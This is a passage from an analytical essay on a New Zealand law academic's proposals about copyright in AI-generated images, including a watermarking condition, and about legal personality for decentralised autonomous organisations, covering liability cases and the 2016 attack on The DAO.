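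The Cabinet Office's *Policy Decisions on Copyright including Free Trade Agreement Obligations* (2026) records that on 25 May ministers added a paragraph inviting Brewer to report back by 31 March 2027 on "the proposed copyright framework for GenAI". MBIE's *Updates to the Copyright Act* describes it more cautiously as "a possible copyright framework".

In early December 2026 the report was still to come, and it was unclear which government would receive it. 1News' *Luxon steps in as acting finance minister as five ministers depart* (2026) reported that coalition talks were continuing. Brewer was not among the five departing ministers. Trade agreements require the government to make other changes to the Copyright Act by 1 May 2028, and the British Copyright Council thinks a bill is possible in the first half of 2027. Ministers would have to decide quickly if they wanted that bill to cover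 generative AI.

### Who owns a red chicken?

Sims had tried to answer Brewer's second question in 2025 in *AI, copyright and the image of a red chicken*, which drew on research for an article in the *New Zealand Business Law Quarterly*. She uses pictures of a chicken to explain that an AI image does not infringe copyright merely because the model was trained on thousands of other works. It infringes only if it copies a substantial part of an identifiable work. Copyright also does not protect an artist's style, so anyone may ask for a red chicken in the style of Roy Lichtenstein, provided that Lichtenstein never made a similar chicken.

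The new image must be original to have its own copyright. Sims thinks that the prompt "red chicken" shows too little skill and judgement to qualify, and so does a slightly longer prompt that adds a garden, trees and sunshine. A more detailed prompt of her own might be enough. It describes a close-up photograph of a red shaver chicken in profile, with apple trees to its right, large sunflowers to its left, rays of sunlight and a blurred background. A user might also show enough skill and judgement by starting with a simple image and spending a long time changing it through further prompts.

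Her example of this second route is *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel by the New York artist Kristina Kashtanova. Sims says in the University of Auckland's *Artificial intelligence: creativity or counterfeit?* (2025) that Kashtanova spent days on each image. The US Copyright Office withdrew copyright protection for the images when it learned that AI had generated them, because American law requires a human author.

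Sims thinks that in New Zealand the user would probably be the first owner of copyright in an AI-generated image, but with weaker rights than a painter's. Copyright in a painting lasts for 50 years after the painter's death, while copyright in a computer-generated work lasts for 50 years from the end of the year it was made. Someone who paints a picture at 30 and dies at 80 therefore gets about a century of protection, twice as long as the AI user. The trade agreements will add 20 years to most copyright terms, apparently including the one for computer-generated works. The user would also have no moral rights, such as the painter's right to object to changes that harm her reputation. And because a prompt involves less skill than a painting, only a nearly exact copy of the AI image would infringe.

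In her own article, Sims thinks that New Zealand's existing Copyright Act may already protect some AI-generated art, though no court has decided the point. 95bFM's *Copyrighting AI-generated art w/ the University of Auckland’s Alex Sims* (2025) says flatly that the country currently has no protection for it.

### A work with no human author

Under the Act, a work is computer-generated only if a computer produced it in "circumstances such that there is no human author of the work". Under section 5(2)(a), the author of such a work is whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work".

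Sims uses the skill in the prompt to show that the image is original, but then treats the image as a work with no human author. If the user's skill shaped the image, the user seems to be a human author, and the image should get the same rights as a painting. If it did not, it is hard to see why that skill should count towards originality. Sims could instead say that a computer-generated work is original so long as it is not copied. But then the prompt "red chicken" might be enough, and her test would no longer exclude the simplest images.

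Massey and colleagues have the same worry about originality. They agree that work on prompts and revisions could make an AI-assisted work original, but doubt that a work created entirely by a machine could be. They also doubt that typing prompts and editing the results counts as undertaking the "arrangements", a term that sounds to them more like designing and training the model. By contrast, *Your face, their data*, from another New Zealand law firm, Duncan Cotterill, treats the person who enters the prompt as the author.

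An English decision on the same words gives Bell Gully some support. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), the judge held that the programmer of a pool video game had made the arrangements for the images on the screen, and that the player had not. But a player who pots a ball contributes nothing artistic, while Sims chose the breed, the light and the background. Her view of ownership seems reasonable for a detailed prompt. (A provider's terms of use may settle the matter anyway, by transferring whatever rights exist.)

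Parliament could fix the problem by changing the provision. Joshua Yuvaraj, the Auckland law lecturer, recommended amending the British version to better suit AI outputs, according to the University of Auckland's *Submission to UK Copyright and AI Consultation* (2025). He sent a copy of the submission to MBIE because New Zealand had borrowed the provision from Britain. The British government has since proposed to remove protection for works made solely by AI and keep it for sufficiently original works made with AI's help. The same change in New Zealand would avoid Sims's difficulty, but it would also remove the weaker category in which she wants to put AI images, so courts would have to choose between full copyright and none.

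### The watermark proposal

Sims wants people to label AI images as AI-generated. She would amend the Act so that the owner of an AI image could sue for infringement only if they had "sufficiently watermarked" it. She later said that the image's metadata, the information stored with the file, should also state its origin.

This sanction is attractive because no agency has to enforce it. An owner who wants to sue has a reason to comply, and a defendant has a reason to check whether the owner did. But it does not deter people who never intended to sue, including those who make deepfakes or fill websites with cheap pictures. It could also reward concealment. Someone who passes off an AI image as a painting keeps the right to sue and gets a painter's stronger protection, unless the defendant can prove that AI made it.

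Parliament would need to decide what "sufficiently" means. Websites often strip metadata, and a copier can crop out a visible mark, so the fair test would be whether the owner marked the image when first publishing it. Parliament would also need to say how much use of AI makes an image an AI image, since a photographer might use AI only to remove a lamp post.

International law is a more serious obstacle. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, forbids its members from subjecting "the enjoyment and the exercise" of copyright to any formality. In *Zombie Copyright*, Lessig (2026) describes how the United States moved towards this standard in 1976 by no longer requiring creators to register their works or put a copyright notice on them, a change he considers a disaster. Sims's proposal would bring back a kind of notice, and its rule against suing would affect the exercise of copyright.

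New Zealand might argue that the treaty protects authors and so doesn't cover an image with no human author. Many countries give such images no copyright, so granting copyright with a condition attached seems harmless. But Sims would protect only images that show a user's skill or effort, which are the ones most likely to have an author. New Zealand could instead apply the rule only to its own works, because the treaty's ban protects foreign ones, but local artists would then have weaker rights at home than foreigners. A separate labelling law would avoid the treaty problem, though an agency would have to enforce it.

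### Payment and control

In her 2024 lecture, Sims argued that too much intellectual property protection stifles creativity. Consistent with this, she would give AI images limited protection and leave artistic styles free for anyone to use.

Her views on training are harder to reconcile. When discussing AI art in 2025, she said, "All of us, artists, everybody, are copying from what we know." Alsup reasoned similarly when he compared training to an aspiring writer's reading. Sims could reply, as Chhabria did, that using books to teach children to write is nothing like using them to build a product. She could also distinguish between paying creators and letting them control how their work is used. Her blockchain example in the lecture concerned rights that get in the way of a new technology, and in 2026 she asked only for "some recompense" for creators.

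Under a statutory licence, developers could train on any published work for a set fee, and no owner could refuse. Sims has not proposed one in her articles. She recommends ordinary copyright with no exception for training, which lets owners refuse permission as well as charge for it.

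## Should an organisation run by software be a legal person?

Sims made her most ambitious proposal for changing the law in 2019, before any of her articles on AI. She argued in the *New Zealand Law Review* that decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) should have legal personality, so that a DAO could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name, as a company can. She also wanted a DAO's token holders to have limited liability, so that they could lose only what they had put in.

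### How a DAO works

A DAO keeps its rules in smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain. Suppose 50 people set up a DAO to plant native trees. Each pays $200 into a smart contract and receives 100 tokens, which carry one vote each, so the contract holds $10,000 and there are 5,000 votes. Any holder may propose a payment, and a proposal passes if holders cast at least 1,500 votes and most are in favour. One member proposes buying $3,000 of seedlings from a nursery. The proposal passes by 1,400 votes to 600, and the contract sets the money aside. When a member confirms that the seedlings have arrived, the contract pays the nursery, so no treasurer can refuse to pay or steal the money.

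Many DAOs are less automatic than this. In some, members vote in a chat group and a developer then has to update the code.

"Autonomous" is a confusing word here. According to the Law Commission's *Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs)* (2024), a study of the law in England and Wales, it can mean that an organisation is free of outside laws and institutions, or that its programs run without human intervention. Neither meaning requires AI. The tree planters' contract follows fixed instructions and cannot assess the quality of the seedlings. As advisers to the Finance and Expenditure Committee's *Inquiry into the current and future nature, impact, and risks of cryptocurrencies* (2023), Sims and the lawyer Jeremy Muir warned that smart contracts "are not smart" and are often not legal contracts.

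### Sims's case for legal personality

Sims's 2019 argument starts with why firms exist. The usual answer, which goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, is that they reduce transaction costs. Finding workers and suppliers, bargaining with each of them and making sure they deliver is expensive, so it is often cheaper to bring them under one management. Sims argued that DAOs greatly lower these costs. The tree planters, for instance, don't have to pay anyone to check that each payment matches a vote.

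She also argued that smart contracts can stop people from breaking laws and other rules. A company's directors can pay a dividend that the company can't afford and answer for it later, but a smart contract can be programmed not to pay. This works for rules that a simple program can check, such as a spending limit. Much of the law in Sims's own fields requires judgement, such as whether a contract term causes a "significant imbalance" under the Fair Trading Act. A DAO could now use a language model to assess the term, but its members would then have to trust the model, and DAOs use fixed code so that members don't have to trust anyone.

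Finally, Sims argued that business structures have evolved over the centuries and that DAOs are the next step. Lawmakers have invented new kinds of legal person when commerce needed them, but this history doesn't show that DAOs need a new kind, because a DAO can register as an existing one.

Her PhD thesis, *Decentralised autonomous organisations* (Sims, 2022), is more specific about the legal form. It found that the American limited liability company best suits for-profit DAOs, and that a registered unincorporated nonprofit association best suits the rest. In the thesis's stated conclusions, registration comes closest to a safeguard.

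The thesis also covers disputes, which smart contracts do not eliminate. Sims thinks the traditional institutions are unfit for most disputes involving DAOs and favours online services, which use unusual procedures such as letting anyone appeal a decision. If the parties have agreed to use such a service, she would not let the courts review its rulings, because court cases are slow and expensive and decisions need to be final. This is hard to square with her research on unfair contract terms. A DAO that sold to the public could put the online service in its standard terms, and customers would "agree" to it in the same way that they agree to everything else. (New Zealand's Arbitration Act requires a separate written agreement before an arbitration clause binds a consumer. Her proposal would need something similar.)

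### What happens without reform

If the tree planters never register anything, a court may still have to decide their group's legal status. Under New Zealand's Partnership Law Act 2019, people who carry on a business together with a view to profit are partners, whether or not they realise it, and are personally liable for the firm's debts. Tree planting for its own sake probably isn't a business. But suppose the members plan to sell carbon credits and share the proceeds, and their seedlings carry a disease that destroys a neighbour's $400,000 kiwifruit crop. If they are partners, the neighbour might be able to recover the whole loss from a member who put in $200. If most members use pseudonyms, the neighbour would probably sue one who had used a real name.

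American courts have taken seriously the possibility that a DAO's members could be liable for what it does. The Law Commission explains that, in a case against Ooki DAO, a court rejected the argument that a DAO is a technology rather than a group of people. It treated the DAO as an unincorporated association whose members could be liable for regulatory breaches. The International Bar Association's *Decentralised autonomous organisations and liability in litigation* describes *Sarcuni v bZx DAO*, in which the court allowed users' negligence claim to proceed against a DAO as a general partnership of token holders with governance rights. The court did not decide that anybody had to pay. Jethani, in *We can DAO it*, draws a similar warning about personal liability from *Samuels v Lido DAO*.

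The Law Commission accepts that a DAO could be a partnership, but doubts that courts would often find that a changing group of pseudonymous strangers had agreed to run a business together. Some DAOs would instead be unincorporated associations, whose members are generally liable only for their own acts and those of their agents. New Zealand inherited its test for partnership from England, so its courts may well take the same view. The risk to a passive token holder is therefore real but probably smaller than the American cases suggest.

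Even so, Sims is right to call both categories an "ill fit". An unincorporated association has no legal personality in England or New Zealand, so it is unclear who owns the treasury or who has a contract with the nursery.

### Tse's objections

Nathan Tse (2020), in *Decentralised Autonomous Organisations and the Corporate Form*, argues that some of the supposed benefits of DAOs are "overly simplified". He cites Sims for the point that token holders own the DAO, but he is criticising enthusiasts in general, who say that a DAO's owners avoid the cost of supervising managers by making decisions themselves. Tse accepts that this cost may fall but thinks others replace it, because members scattered around the world have to coordinate and many will not bother to vote.

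A DAO also needs a small team to write its code. This team chooses the voting rules and is likely to keep a considerable share of the tokens. Tse points out that a DAO's members are trusting the developers to be honest and competent, even when people call the DAO "trustless".

The Law Commission's findings support him. Usually few token holders vote, and some evidence suggests that a small group holds most of the tokens in many DAOs. Among the tree planters, anyone who bought 1,500 tokens could pass a proposal alone if the other members ignored it. Davidson, in *The nature of the decentralised autonomous organisation*, tests DAOs against economic theories of the firm. He finds that they save some transaction costs but have problems with governance and participation.

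Sims does not seem to have answered Tse by name, though her thesis discusses some of the same issues. She found that DAOs use complex arrangements to vet proposals and make up for a lack of strategic oversight. Some have abandoned one vote per token because it concentrates power. They may give more weight to members with a good reputation, or use "conviction voting", in which support for a proposal grows the longer holders keep their tokens committed to it. These methods may work well, but they take time and attention, which are transaction costs too.

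According to Jenkins (2022) in *IMHO*, a column for company directors, Sims thought it extremely unlikely that existing companies would turn into DAOs. She expected that founders of new organisations would increasingly have to choose between a company and a DAO.

### The attack on The DAO

The DAO was a venture capital fund on the Ethereum blockchain that raised about $150 million in 2016. Its members were supposed to vote on which projects to fund. That June, an attacker noticed that the fund's smart contract sent out each withdrawal before reducing the withdrawer's balance. The attacker used a program to withdraw the same money repeatedly before the balance was updated, and took roughly a third of the fund. The contract had followed its code exactly, but the members had not intended the code to allow this.

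They got their money back because most of the Ethereum network agreed to override the code by altering the blockchain itself. Jenkins blames The DAO's inability to change its own rules, and says that later DAOs have learnt from it. Sims similarly writes in her thesis that a DAO must be able to change its rules to survive, because contracts may contain errors and unforeseen events may occur.

This is a sensible reply, but it weakens her argument that smart contracts prevent illegal conduct. If members can vote to change the rules, they can vote to remove a rule that keeps them within the law. A DAO could make such changes very difficult, but then it might not be able to fix a mistake in time.

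### Is a special legal form necessary?

Wyoming's 2021 Act was the first to fully recognise a DAO as a distinct legal entity, according to Charlton, Adams and Whang in *The Decentralised Autonomous Organization*. The Law Commission concluded that England and Wales do not currently need a distinct legal entity for DAOs. It found no consensus on what such an entity should look like, and thought that the law of organisations should generally not depend on technology. It also noted that critics have sometimes found special forms like Wyoming's more onerous for DAOs. It would start by removing obstacles to the technology from company law and money-laundering rules.

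However, the Commission wants the government to consider introducing a form of nonprofit association with limited liability and legal personality, similar to the American one that Sims recommends for nonprofit DAOs.

New Zealand law already allows something close to a legal person run by software. The tree planters have enough members to register as an incorporated society, and if they wanted to make a profit they could form a company with at least one director. Either would give them legal personality and limited liability, and they could write token voting into its constitution. They would lose their anonymity and have to put named people in charge, which many DAO enthusiasts would hate. That seems fair, because limited liability would leave the neighbour to bear any part of the kiwifruit loss that the treasury couldn't cover, and the neighbour should at least be able to find out who was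 running the organisation.

### The 2023 select committee report

Sims and Muir gave Parliament more cautious advice than readers of Sims's 2019 article might expect. They wrote that New Zealand would need legislation to accommodate DAOs "in the near future", and that without it, DAOs set up there would probably register overseas. But they did not recommend legislating immediately. Australia was planning a new type of company for DAOs, but Sims and Muir argued that amending company law would not be enough because many DAOs are not meant to make a profit.

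They wanted New Zealand to be a "fast follower" instead. A new working group of government agencies would watch developments abroad and be ready to act quickly if a consensus emerged. Meanwhile, regulators should be "patient and tolerant" with people who adapted existing legal structures. The Finance and Expenditure Committee adopted all 22 of the advisers' recommendations in August 2023 and asked the government to consider them.

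Jutel argued in *Light touch approach far heavy enough* that the committee's report was based more on "hype and wish fulfilment" than on the record of cryptocurrencies. He criticised the report's enthusiasm for the industry in general rather than its advice on DAOs, which was not reckless.

A new government replied in March 2024 with its *Government Response to Report of Finance and Expenditure Committee on the Inquiry* (2024), in which it welcomed the report and promised to keep considering its recommendations. The response lists existing work on matters such as tax guidance and money laundering, but does not mention DAOs or the proposed working group. Two of the committee's members, Nicola Willis and Andrew Bayly, were ministers by then, so the government must have known about the advice.

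New Zealand can also be a fast follower only if another country acts first. Australia's Treasurer backed the new company structure in December 2021, but *Towards Legal Recognition of Decentralised Autonomous Organisations* (2024) was still evaluating the options. It reported over 2,300 active DAOs worldwide, holding more than US$26 billion. The Law Commission found no consensus later in 2024, so by the advisers' own test New Zealand had no reason to hurry.

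### Sims's worry about automatic enforcement

By April 2024 Sims was worried about the same feature of blockchain that she had once hoped would keep organisations within the law. Her inaugural lecture imagined one traveller whose payment is blocked over a carbon allowance and another who is refused a ticket because they "hadn't acted as well as" they could. Sims still approved of new forms of money, especially ones that work with smart contracts, but she objected to people having no choice about which money they use and how they can use it.

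Choice does separate the two cases to some extent. The tree planters agreed to their rules and can sell their tokens, while someone with only one kind of money is stuck with whatever rules come with it. (Sims and Muir had recommended in 2022 that the Reserve Bank continue designing a digital currency, so the question was not remote.)

Enforcing rules through code can remove the chance of an exception as well as the choice to disobey. A person who breaks an ordinary rule can explain why afterwards, and a court or an official may excuse them. But if code blocks the payment, a passenger trying to get to a funeral may have nobody to ask for an exception. The same is true of a DAO that can't make an urgent payment because its rules don't cover the emergency.

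### Does the argument extend to AI?

Sims's argument about DAOs concerns organisations with human members, who own the tokens, vote on proposals and need protection from one another's debts. It does not by itself support making an AI system a legal person, and she does not appear to have argued for that.

Tse's example of a project called terra0 would test the boundary. Drones and satellites would monitor a forest, and software would decide how much timber to sell. The forest would eventually repay its founders, buy itself and carry on without them. It would still need some way to hold property and make contracts, but there would be no members left for limited liability to protect. Tse excludes the question of AI personhood from his article.

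Tse notes that a DAO's members can be machines as well as humans. If Parliament recognised DAOs as legal persons without requiring any identifiable people, an AI system that controlled most of the tokens could control a legal person, even if Parliament never meant to allow it. New Zealand company law requires every director to be human, and a similar rule for DAOs would at least leave somebody answerable.
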